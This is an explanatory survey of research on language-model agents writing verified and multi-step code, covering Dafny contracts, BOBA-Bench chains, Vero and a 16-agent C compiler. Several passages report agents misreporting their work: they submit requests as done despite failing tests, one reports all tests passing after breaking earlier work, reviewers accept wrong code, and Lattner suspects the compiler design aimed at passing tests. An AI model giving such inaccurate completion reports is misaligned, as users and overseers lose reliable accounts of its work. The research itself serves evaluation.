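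The first function below adds up the digits of a number. It is adapted from *Local Success Does Not Compose*, the project page of the DafnyComp benchmark, which is described later in this section. The second function prints a row of stars, and the third combines the first two, so that 352 gives ten stars. `method` is Dafny's word for an ordinary function, `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. An `invariant` is a statement that holds before a loop starts and after every pass, which Dafny needs to reason about the loop.

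```dafny
method DigitSum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total >= 0
{
  var rest := n;
  total := 0;
  while rest > 0
    invariant total >= 0
  {
    total := total + rest % 10;
    rest := rest / 10;
  }
}

method Stars(count: int) returns (line: string)
  requires count >= 0
  ensures |line| == count
{
  line := "";
  while |line| < count
    invariant |line| <= count
  {
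    line := line + "*";
  }
}

method DigitStars(n: int) returns (line: string)
  requires n >= 0
{
  var total := DigitSum(n);
  line := Stars(total);
}
```

Dafny accepts all three. `DigitSum` guarantees that `total` is at least 0, which is exactly what `Stars` requires.

Without the line `ensures total >= 0`, `DigitSum` still passes because Dafny has less to prove, and `Stars` still passes because it hasn't changed. But Dafny rejects `DigitStars` at the call to `Stars`, because the contract of `DigitSum` now allows `total` to be −5, which can't be the length of a row of stars.

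The program would still run correctly, since a sum of digits is never negative. The contract only omits a fact that the next function depends on. Dafny can't distinguish this harmless omission from a real fault, so it reports an error in both cases, before the program runs. In effect, it checks that the specifications of the parts imply the specification of the whole, which here is the contract of `DigitStars`.

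The shop's two changes would cause a similar alarm if change A gave `price` the precondition that every remembered price equals the stored one. Change B's `set_prices` does not guarantee this, so Dafny would reject any code that called `set_prices` and then `price`.

### Models that had to write the contracts

In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write contracts that fit together. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, began with 300 programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which every function's output is the next one's input. The functions were originally Python solutions to programming puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated the chains into Dafny. The researchers then deleted the functions' contracts and asked 13 models to write them again.

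With eight attempts per program, the models nearly always wrote valid Dafny, but the verifier accepted only 3.69% of the results on average, according to the September 2025 version of the paper. On two earlier benchmarks of single functions, it accepted at least 58%. The 3.69% average doesn't match the paper's own scores for the 13 models, which average about 1.3%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 7%.

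The version Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) published at the ICLR conference adds 100 programs whose functions call each other in branching patterns. It gives lower figures for the chains, 2% for the best model and less than 1% for most models.

The researchers also sorted 900 failures by cause, mostly with a program, and checked a tenth of them by hand.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
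| Specification fragility | 39.2% | A digit-sum function lacks the postcondition that its result is at least 0 |
| Implementation and proof disagree | 21.7% | A model adds the claim that 0 is at least 1 |
| Unstable reasoning | 14.1% | A loop invariant stops holding after a few passes |
| Other | 25.0% | Syntax errors and timeouts |

The stars example shows the first type. Only this type is clearly about how functions fit together, since a bad loop invariant can just as easily spoil a program with one function.

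*Local Success Does Not Compose* reports an experiment in which models failed to write contracts that matched where one function called another, so the verifier rejected the programs. With a test suite instead of a verifier, the same omission might have gone unnoticed until the program ran. Despite what the title may suggest, the experiment did not find that functions with finished proofs broke when they were joined.

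Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture limits them, but their evidence is weak. In DafnyBench, one of the two single-function benchmarks, the contracts are already written and the model supplies missing proof hints. The drop from at least 58% to 3.69% therefore reflects a different task as well as more functions. A fairer comparison would delete the contracts of the same functions and test them one by one.

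The way the researchers built the benchmark is also evidence against their conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the correct versions of all 300 programs, including their contracts. It could revise each program up to ten times using the verifier's error messages, and 564 of 1,200 attempts (47%) succeeded. In the test itself, apparently without those messages, the same model restored working contracts for only 3.3% of the programs. Much of the difference probably comes from the feedback, though the model was also free to choose the code when it wrote the originals.

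### Newer models with the contracts in place

Most of the models in DafnyCOMP date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. On DafnyBench, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) reported a best score of 68%. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a later run with newer models reached about 89%.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tests models on much larger software, using 849 functions from eight verified systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a memory allocator. In each task, the model must prove that one function meets its contract. As is usual in modular verification, the verifier assumes that every other function meets its own contract, so if every proof succeeds, the functions also fit together.

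Claude Opus 4.5, as an agent that could run the verifier, proved 94% of the functions at an average cost of $13.65 each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 81%, and o4-mini, a smaller and older model, proved 17%. Sonnet 4.5's first attempt succeeded on only 3% of the tasks, which is close to the scores in DafnyCOMP and supports the idea that the models tested there mainly lacked feedback.

Human experts had written all the contracts and often the lemmas, which are intermediate statements that break a long proof into steps. Yang and colleagues repeated the test without the lemmas on 460 functions whose original proofs used them. Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92% to 87%, and the average cost rose to $52. In the hardest project, which manages groups of servers, it proved 41% of these functions at $96 each. The researchers say they have no evidence that models can break a goal for a whole project into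 the right contract for every function.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing both code and proofs for 43 software projects translated into Lean, a language whose programs can include computer-checked proofs. People had reviewed the 2,705 specifications, which were fixed in advance. The agents had 90 minutes per project, and a project counted as finished only if the agent proved every specification. In a second version of the test, the agents were given the code and wrote only the proofs.

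| Agent | Finished, writing code and proofs | Finished, writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

In its best run, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 63% of the projects. The unfinished projects are not integration gaps, because Lean shows which specifications lack a proof. Ten of these 16 projects still had more than five specifications left to prove. The two Claude models were often still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gap between agents.

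In Vero, specifications that mentioned several functions or another module failed only slightly more often than others in the same project. Those that used one of the project's supplied definitions failed about 15 percentage points more often, and those that called one function repeatedly failed about 12 points more often. This fits poorly with the emphasis Xu and colleagues place on function boundaries, though the agents in Vero didn't have to write the specifications.

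In 80 of the 82 successful runs, at least one lemma was used for two or more specifications, and lemmas made up over 70% of the typical proof. Someone who divides such a job among agents should probably look for the shared lemmas first, because agents that each work on one specification would otherwise have to discover the same lemmas separately.

### Contracts in ordinary language

Most software has no formal contracts, and writing them takes expertise. Li and Song tried contracts in plain English for C and C++ programs, where a common error is to use memory that the program has already released. Their tool, NLForge, starts with functions that call no others and works up to their callers. For each function, a language model writes a short summary of what callers must ensure, such as that memory "must not have been previously freed", and what the function does in return. The model then checks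 each caller against the summaries.

This worked better than giving the model the whole program at once on several groups of test programs, especially for smaller models. Other groups remained difficult, and dividing the program sometimes caused new errors. The verdict is also a model's judgement, so it is less certain than a proof. But English can express things that programmers seldom put into formal contracts. If someone extended the method beyond memory errors, the summary for `clip_length` could mention seconds and the one for `label` milliseconds, and a model might detect the mismatch.

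### Specifications that allow the wrong result

A proof shows only that code meets its specification. The contract of `DigitStars` doesn't mention digits, so if the body of `DigitSum` were just `total := 0`, Dafny would still accept all three functions, and the program would print an empty line for every number. The clip site could fail in the same way if both functions' contracts required only that durations be at least 0. The proof would succeed, and the page would still show 0:00.

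Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, that several specifications contradicted each other, or that the project's own reference code violated one. While they were building the benchmark, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But this method finds only specifications that nothing can satisfy or that conflict with the code. It would miss a specification that permits 0:00 for a three-minute clip, because that is easy to satisfy. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) describe judging the quality of specifications as the bottleneck for verified code from language models.

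A specification can also leave out something that matters to users. In five of Vero's runs, the agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original. The new code gave correct results but was less efficient, and no specification covered speed.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

The best evidence about complete verified systems predates AI agents. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent over eight months looking for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense.

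Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and one year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users, but they take the absence of protocol bugs as a sign that verification works.

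| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |

A network can deliver a request twice, so IronFleet's code discarded duplicates, but one of the specification bugs was that the specification didn't require this. When the researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the system still passed verification, although a request to add one to a counter could now add two. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the application could remove duplicates itself, and they added a comment to the code.

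Fonseca and colleagues confirmed the gap by combining IronFleet's specification with that of a counter that used it. They could then prove that a single operation might leave the counter at any value, a weakness that the proof of IronFleet alone could not expose.

The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a user who saw a post had also seen its photo, but it checked for the post a second time instead of the photo, so the check always succeeded.

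The 11 bugs in the connecting code arose because the network, disk or computer did not behave as the verified code assumed. Five involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved limits such as the maximum message size. Nine made servers crash or hang. For example, Verdi's server crashed when a request arrived in pieces because it assumed that one network read would return the whole request.

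Chapar's protocol assumed a network that never lost or repeated a message, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can do both. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. Like Boeing's emulator, the assumed network was a stand-in, and the proof applied only to networks that behaved like it.

The verification tools could also fail. The program that ran IronFleet's verifier stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so if the underlying prover crashed, the program reported that the code had passed, even if the code asserted something false. IronFleet's distribution also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

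Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three and no bugs in its connecting code. This supports the explanation, but it is only one case.

To find bugs like these, Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests called PK. It runs Verdi's connecting code without the verified part, and checks that messages arrive intact and that saved data survives a restart. It also deliberately repeats and reorders network messages and interrupts disk writes. To test a specification, it disables parts of the code and checks whether verification still succeeds. Verification still succeeded when the researchers disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicates. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers already knew about those bugs when they designed it, so its success rate on new ones is unknown. PK has little code to cover, because the specifications,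 connecting code and auxiliary tools where the bugs occurred typically total only a few hundred lines.

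## Chains of twenty coding requests, each built on the last

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the code around a verified core. An agent extending ordinary software rarely has a verified core, and often nobody has tested the previous agent's code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when a project grows this way through 20 requests. The requests come one at a time, so unlike the pairs in CooperBench, agents never edit the same code at once.

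### How BOBA-Bench works

BOBA-Bench is a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A program searched each project's history for stretches of commits that changed both the code and its tests. A stretch became a request if its new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote a description of the required behaviour from the tests, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three families had to agree that each description was specific enough, and the developers' changes had to pass every test at every point in the chain.

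An agent receives the 20 descriptions one by one. For each, it starts a new conversation, with no memory of the earlier ones, and works on the code it left after the previous request. It can run the code and any tests it can see or write, and it submits its work when it thinks the request is done. The benchmark then runs the hidden tests for this request and all the earlier ones, and moves on to the next request whatever the result. The agent never learns the result or that it is working on a chain.

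A *silent miss* is work that an agent reports as done even though the hidden tests for that request fail. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

### Four success rates

| What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One request, taken singly | About 95% on average |
| One request inside a chain | 66% to 84%, depending on the model |
| A chain whose final code passes every hidden test | 51% on average |
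| A chain that also had no miss or regression on the way | 39% on average |

The first figure is close to the 94% that the ten models averaged when they started from the developers' code. That experiment included a point in a project only if the model had also reached it through its own work with every earlier request passing, so it left out some of the hardest stretches.

The second figure is lower mainly because of how the benchmark counts completed requests. A request is complete only if any failing tests from earlier requests now pass too. An agent that misses request 3 and never repairs it gets no credit for requests 4 to 20, however well it does them. Agents failed 27% of all requests, but they made a new mistake in only 8.6%. In the other 18%, they did the new work correctly but didn't fix an earlier failure.

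The last two figures differ because agents sometimes repair a mistake before the chain ends. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, ended 67% of chains with working code and completed 56% without making a mistake along the way. For Claude Opus 4.8, the weakest, the figures were 39% and 28%.

### How errors compound over twenty steps

If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance that all 20 succeed is (1 − p)^20. That chance is 54% at a failure rate of 3% and 29% at 6%, close to the results for the best and worst models. At the 95% success rate for single requests, it is 36%, not far from the 39% that the models averaged.

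Cuadron and Gupta do the same calculation with each model's rate of first failures and come within three points of its real share of clean chains. The close match is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it seems, because they took the rate from the same chains, and the formula gives a similar answer even if the rate varies somewhat along the way. The rates at different points in the chain are more informative, and they rise. For Opus 5.5, the rate of first failures rose from 1.9% in requests 1 to 5 to 3.5% in requests 16 to 20. For GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. The chains still clean at request 16 are probably the easier ones, which should lower the rate, so the rise suggests that requests get harder as a project grows.

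Real chains also differ from one another far more than they would if errors were independent. On their first attempts, all ten models failed 44 of the 280 chains and all ten completed 46. If the models had failed independently, both groups would probably be empty. When two models both failed in the same chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. Repeated attempts also helped less than independent attempts would have. An agent with a 51% chance on each of eight independent attempts would complete a chain at least once 99.7% of the time, but the models did so for only 71% of chains on average. Some requests are hard for every agent, or have tests that are hard to satisfy.

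Independence also fails because a mistake changes the code that later requests build on. Agents seldom fix these mistakes. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

### Working code and broken code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents' code is harder to build on than developers' code. They had the agent attempt the same request on two versions of a project at the same stage, one written by the developers and one by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until it passed its hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate on agent code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and averaged one point lower.

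In another experiment, five models continued from their own silent misses as if nothing had gone wrong. The table shows how often the next request failed its own tests, not counting inherited failures.

| Model | After a request that passed | After a silent miss | Same requests as after the miss, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
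| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | Not measured |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | Not measured |

Comparing the first two columns exaggerates the harm, because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. The last column corrects for this by using the model's results on the same requests with correct code. After this correction, an undetected mistake multiplies the failure rate by about 1.7 for Fable 5, 2.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.5 for Kimi K3. The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance.

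The penalty was still 14 to 26 points when the next request did not touch the missed request's code, which fits poorly with the idea that the next request fails because it uses the broken code. The samples were small, and Cuadron and Gupta offer no explanation. The new code might call the broken code without changing it, or the agent's version might contain other faults that the hidden tests don't cover.

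Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached much the same conclusion with 100 shorter sequences of three tasks. They ran each later task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own, and compared 1,996 such pairs. The agents' success rate was 5.6 points lower on their own code, and the gap grew to 14 points when the tests of earlier tasks also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agents' starting versions failed an earlier test. When the agent's earlier code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on it than on the developers' code, a difference that could be chance. The developers' changes typically covered only 17 lines, so the study provides little evidence about whether agents' code becomes hard to extend after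 large changes.

Mistakes also persist in other programming languages. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 features to build in two to ten stages, in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. Agents met a stage's new requirements in 70.2% of cases when the previous stage had passed, and in 22.6% when it had failed. Inherited mistakes don't account for that whole gap, because a hard feature is likely to be hard at every stage. But in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

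### Breaking what already worked

A silent miss is not an integration gap, because the request's own hidden tests detect it. A regression can occur even if every request passes its own tests. In 23% to 43% of attempts at a BOBA-Bench chain, depending on the model, work on a later request broke a test that had been passing. This is interference, in the terms used for the clip site.

Cuadron and Gupta examined the first failure in each chain, because anything the agent broke there had worked until then. In 38.5% of these failures, the code passed all the new request's tests and failed only on older behaviour, so anyone who checked just the new request would have accepted the work. Of the first failures that included a regression, 85% broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back, so the agent was usually breaking its own work.

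One example comes from Cleo, a library for writing command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are lines starting with `@` that pass a function to other code when Python defines it. Any of the three, used alone, had to register the function as a command. Request 9 asked for a way to stack them on one function, with `@command` completing the registration. GPT-5.6 did both. Simplified to two decorators, the change looked like this:

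```python
commands = {}

# After request 8
def argument(name):
    def decorate(function):
        commands[function.__name__] = [name]
        return function
    return decorate

@argument("path")
def show(path):
    print(path)

assert "show" in commands    # passes

# After request 9
def argument(name):
    def decorate(function):
        function.arguments = [name]
        return function
    return decorate

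def command(function):
    commands[function.__name__] = function.arguments
    return function

@command
@argument("path")
def copy(path):
    print(path)

assert "copy" in commands    # passes

@argument("path")
def delete(path):
    print(path)

assert "delete" in commands    # fails
```

Before making the change, the agent checked the project's history for behaviour it ought to preserve. It found that the latest commit had introduced the decorators and concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That commit was the agent's own work on request 8. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

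How badly the agent reasoned is debatable. The description of request 9 does not mention a decorator used alone, and four other models broke the same two tests on their first attempts. In most projects, the tests from request 8 would have been in the repository, and running them would have revealed the problem.

BOBA-Bench's hidden tests can cause a regression. In the lkml project, request 2 called for output without a colon, though two old tests expected one. The developers had updated those tests, but the agents could see only the old versions. At request 4, which asked for an unrelated new method, Fable 5 saw the old tests fail, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed. Restoring the colon broke requests 2 and 3.

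GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 had success rates 4 to 5 percentage points higher on the next request when they could see the tests from earlier requests. Part of the gain may have come from names and conventions the agents saw in those tests.

Memory may matter more. In an earlier set of runs, each agent kept one conversation for the whole chain. Fable 5 passed every request in 66% of those chains, compared with 36% when each request started a new conversation. The figures were 52% and 36% for GPT-6 Astra, 48% and 33% for Kimi K3, and 44% and 33% for GPT-5.6. Cuadron and Gupta warn that the two set-ups are not interchangeable, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but all four models did better with a single conversation.

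The agents in FeatureArc also kept one conversation, and only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked had broken something older. The tasks averaged fewer than four stages, though, so there was less existing behaviour to break.

### Agents checking their own work and each other's

Agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). These figures imply a failure rate of roughly 9% for submissions without a passing run. As with the two clip functions, an agent that misunderstands a request will probably write tests that share the misunderstanding.

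In at least 43 of 300 sampled misses, the agent submitted its work even though a test that later failed in the hidden check had already failed in the agent's own run.

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent would catch what the first one missed. They gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations to accept or reject. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same model for the same request. The reviewer didn't know who had written the code, and it could write and run its own tests. On average, reviewers were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

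Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own mistakes, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' mistakes. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected only 8% of the correct implementations but still accepted 77% of the wrong ones.

The sample is hard because every wrong implementation had already got past the model that wrote it. Rajasekaran's evaluator, which found dead buttons by using a running application, had easier faults to find and clearer evidence. The BOBA-Bench result applies to a reviewer that receives only a description and the finished code.

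### What one message recovers

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much an agent could repair when told that verification had failed but not why. They report several repair rates, which differ mainly in whether the agent still had the conversation in which it made the mistake.

| Conversation and models | What the agent was told | Mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, five models | That verification failed, once | 29% to 45% |
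| Same conversation, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 | Which tests failed, once | 46% and 47% |
| Same conversation, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 | That verification failed, up to eight times | 54% and 59% |
| New conversation, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 | That verification failed, once | 17% and 13% |
| New conversation, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 | Which tests failed, once | 45% and 37% |
| New conversation, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 | That verification failed, up to four times | 29% and 14% |

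An agent in a new conversation has to work out from the code what the earlier agent was trying to do. The rates for new conversations may also be lower because an earlier repair attempt had already failed to fix some of the failures. In both settings, naming the failing tests once worked better than sending the bare message once. In a new conversation, it also worked better than sending the bare message four times.

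The paper also reports results for individual tests. When the agent received the message after every failed request, 28% to 60% of newly failing tests passed after the next request, compared with 8% to 30% when it received no message.

With one message and one repair attempt in a new conversation after each failed request, the average share of chains that ended with working code rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and three of the ten could be due to chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points, probably because an agent that fixes one request without remembering the others can easily break them.

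In the runs with one continuous conversation, the request after a successful repair failed 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. The failures that agents repaired were probably the easier ones, so the repairs probably don't explain the whole difference.

A check doesn't have to be perfect to help. On 100 chains, when GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra got false alarms on one in ten correct submissions, their completion rates were at most two percentage points lower than with a perfect check. When they got false alarms on half of their correct submissions, the rates were 11 to 13 points lower, which erased most of the gain from having a check. A typical run of the hidden tests took about 17 seconds and cost a tenth of a cent in computing. That estimate excludes the larger expense of writing the tests.

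### How closely the chains resemble real projects

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and half of its projects had at most 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain.

The requests also depend on each other less than the word "chain" suggests. Nearly all of them change a file that an earlier request changed, but only 73% use a function, class or module that an earlier request introduced, and 29% use one from the request immediately before. The longest sequence of such dependencies in a typical chain has six links out of a possible 19. If mistakes spread mainly through these links, agents would do worse on a project in which each request depended on the previous one.

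Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. Models wrote and reviewed the descriptions, and no person has yet checked whether they are adequate. Two models together failed to solve 20% of the requests in isolation, with eight attempts each. When models wrote tests from the descriptions alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the test sets, which suggests that the descriptions allow more than one reading. Another model reran the failures that looked suspicious and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests, about one in six, to the hidden tests. But for 96% of the failed requests, at least one model or attempt had succeeded from a correct starting point, so nearly all of them were possible to solve.

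In other respects, the descriptions make the work easier than it would be in practice. Each one is complete, while a developer who takes over a project often has to piece the requirements together from old discussions. *Take It from Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of models and tools on this task, using histories that averaged 187 messages. The combinations fully delivered only 5% of 37 requests, and only 8% when they received the correct requirements directly, so missing information can't be the main reason for the failures. Both figures are rough because the 37 requests came from just seven projects.

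## Large agent projects that had a ready-made test of the whole

The agents in BOBA-Bench never saw the tests used to grade their work. In two much larger projects in 2026, agents had a trusted check of the finished product from the start. In the first, they wrote a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. In the second, they translated an existing program from one programming language into another.

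### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust, from scratch and without internet access. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which consists of thousands of C files. By February 2026, after two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a Linux 6.9 kernel that boots on three processor families.

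There was no lead agent, and the agents could not message each other. They coordinated through a shared Git repository:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents try to claim the same task, Git accepts only the first claim, and the second agent has to pick something else.
2. The agent works in its own copy of the project.
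3. It merges the other agents' changes into its copy, sends the result to the shared repository and deletes the text file.
4. A new session starts with no memory, reads the project's notes and looks for the next task.

Merge conflicts were frequent, though Carlini says the agents could resolve them. Claiming tasks kept agents from duplicating work but did not make the pieces fit together. That depended on the tests, and Carlini spent most of his effort on them. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts that built open-source programs, because an agent with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem.

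Agents left to themselves would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it can recognise a regression, but different agents get different samples. Sixteen independent 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests.

While many tests were failing for separate reasons, the work was easy to divide, since each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program to compile, such as the databases SQLite and Redis.

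### When the only test left was the kernel

Compiling the kernel was a single test that either passed or failed. Each of the sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so together they got no further than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, the established compiler that people commonly use to build Linux. A compiler turns each C file into a separate piece of machine code, and another program, the linker, joins the pieces. Compilers for the same processor follow shared conventions about how the pieces call each other, so one kernel can contain files from two compilers. Carlini's new test used this:

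1. Pick some of the kernel's files at random. Compile these with the new compiler and the rest, which is most of the kernel, with GCC.
2. Link all the pieces and try to run the kernel.
3. If it works, the bug is not in the chosen files, so pick others.
4. If it fails, switch some of the chosen files back to GCC and try again, until only a few suspects remain.

Agents with different selections of files found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. The UT Austin lecture slides *Parallel subagents* generalize from this that a broad assignment such as "fix the compiler" doesn't divide the work, and that each agent needs its own failure to investigate.

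### Files that fail only in pairs

In this test, GCC's files are a very good stand-in for the files that the new compiler will eventually have to produce, but passing with them doesn't guarantee that the new compiler's own files will work together. Carlini reports that some pairs of files worked when the new compiler built only one of them and failed when it built both.

He gives no example, but a hypothetical one shows how this could happen. Suppose one file calls a function in another and passes it a small number in a register, a storage slot in the processor with room for a larger number. The unused part of the register may contain leftover data. Suppose also that GCC's code clears this data twice, once before the call and again inside the function. The new compiler's code never clears it, because its calling code is written as if the function will do it and its functions are written as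 if the caller has done it. A file from the new compiler then works with any file from GCC, whichever of them makes the call, but two files from the new compiler can fail when one calls the other.

To find such pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, a method from Zeller's *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999). A new version of the debugger GDB no longer worked with Zeller's own software. It differed from the old version in 178,000 lines, and his program found the one change responsible in a few hours. When a single change causes the failure, the method is a binary search that repeatedly tests half of the remaining changes. Zeller also covered failures that need a combination of changes, which he says often occur when people merge work done in parallel.

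Suppose the kernel has eight files and fails only if the new compiler builds both file 3 and file 6. GCC builds every file the table doesn't list.

| Test | Files from the new compiler | Kernel | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Works | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Works | The failure needs files from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Works | It needs file 3 or 4, or both |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | It doesn't need 1 or 2 |
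| 5 | 3 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | File 3 is one culprit |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6 | Fails | It doesn't need 7 or 8 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Works | It needs file 6 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 | Fails | It doesn't need 5, so file 6 is the other culprit |

From test 3 onwards, the new compiler builds all of one half while the search continues in the other. The partner of the file that the search is looking for is therefore always present. In Python, with a made-up kernel:

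```python
def works(new):                # files from the new compiler
    return not {3, 6} <= set(new)

def culprits(files, keep=()):
    if len(files) == 1:
        return files
    middle = len(files) // 2
    a, b = files[:middle], files[middle:]
    if not works([*a, *keep]):
        return culprits(a, keep)
    if not works([*b, *keep]):
        return culprits(b, keep)
    return culprits(a, [*b, *keep]) + culprits(b, [*a, *keep])

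assert culprits([1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8]) == [3, 6]
```

Eight files form 28 pairs, so testing every pair would be slower than this search but manageable. With 2,048 files, there are over two million pairs, while the search needs at most 42 tests to find one bad pair.

Zeller's simplest version assumes that adding files to a failing set never makes the kernel work again, that the failure has only one cause, and that every test has a clear result. The second assumption is false for the kernel because a new compiler has many bugs, but the search still finds one cause, and the agent can fix it and search again. The third is often false for source code because an arbitrary selection of changes may not compile. GCC largely removes that problem here, since any division of the files between the two compilers should produce a complete kernel.

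### What the finished compiler could do

Late in the project, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which runs tests on every change, and stricter rules to stop changes that broke working code. Like a merge queue, this protects the shared version but doesn't make the next improvement easier to write. Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes frequently broke something else. He concludes that the project had nearly reached the model's limits.

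The compiler passes 99% of most test suites and can build large programs such as PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It also has known defects:

- On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version takes more than 60, so the compiler hands this stage to GCC.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
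- It can't build every project.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisation turned off.

The first defect qualifies the main result, since on x86 the compiler builds Linux only with GCC's help. Any kernel that starts passes the end-to-end check, regardless of which compiler built its first stage.

### What outsiders found

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he compares the compiler to a good textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. But he thinks several design choices were aimed at passing tests, and he doubts that the compiler will work well far beyond its test suite.

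Someone had already tested that doubt with randomly generated programs. Without reporting an error, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from a generator called Csmith and 5 of 101 from another, YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group produced both generators, then looked into how wrong the compiler was. YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print, but Csmith can't, so a tester compiles Csmith's programs with two compilers and compares the results.

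A random program that exposes a bug can be very long, so Regehr used a tool that automatically shortens it to a few lines. Such a tool keeps trying smaller inputs and accepts one only if it still triggers the bug, as Regehr explains in *Parallelizing Delta Debugging*. This too is delta debugging, applied to a program's input. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) used the method to reduce a sequence of user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser from 95 to three.

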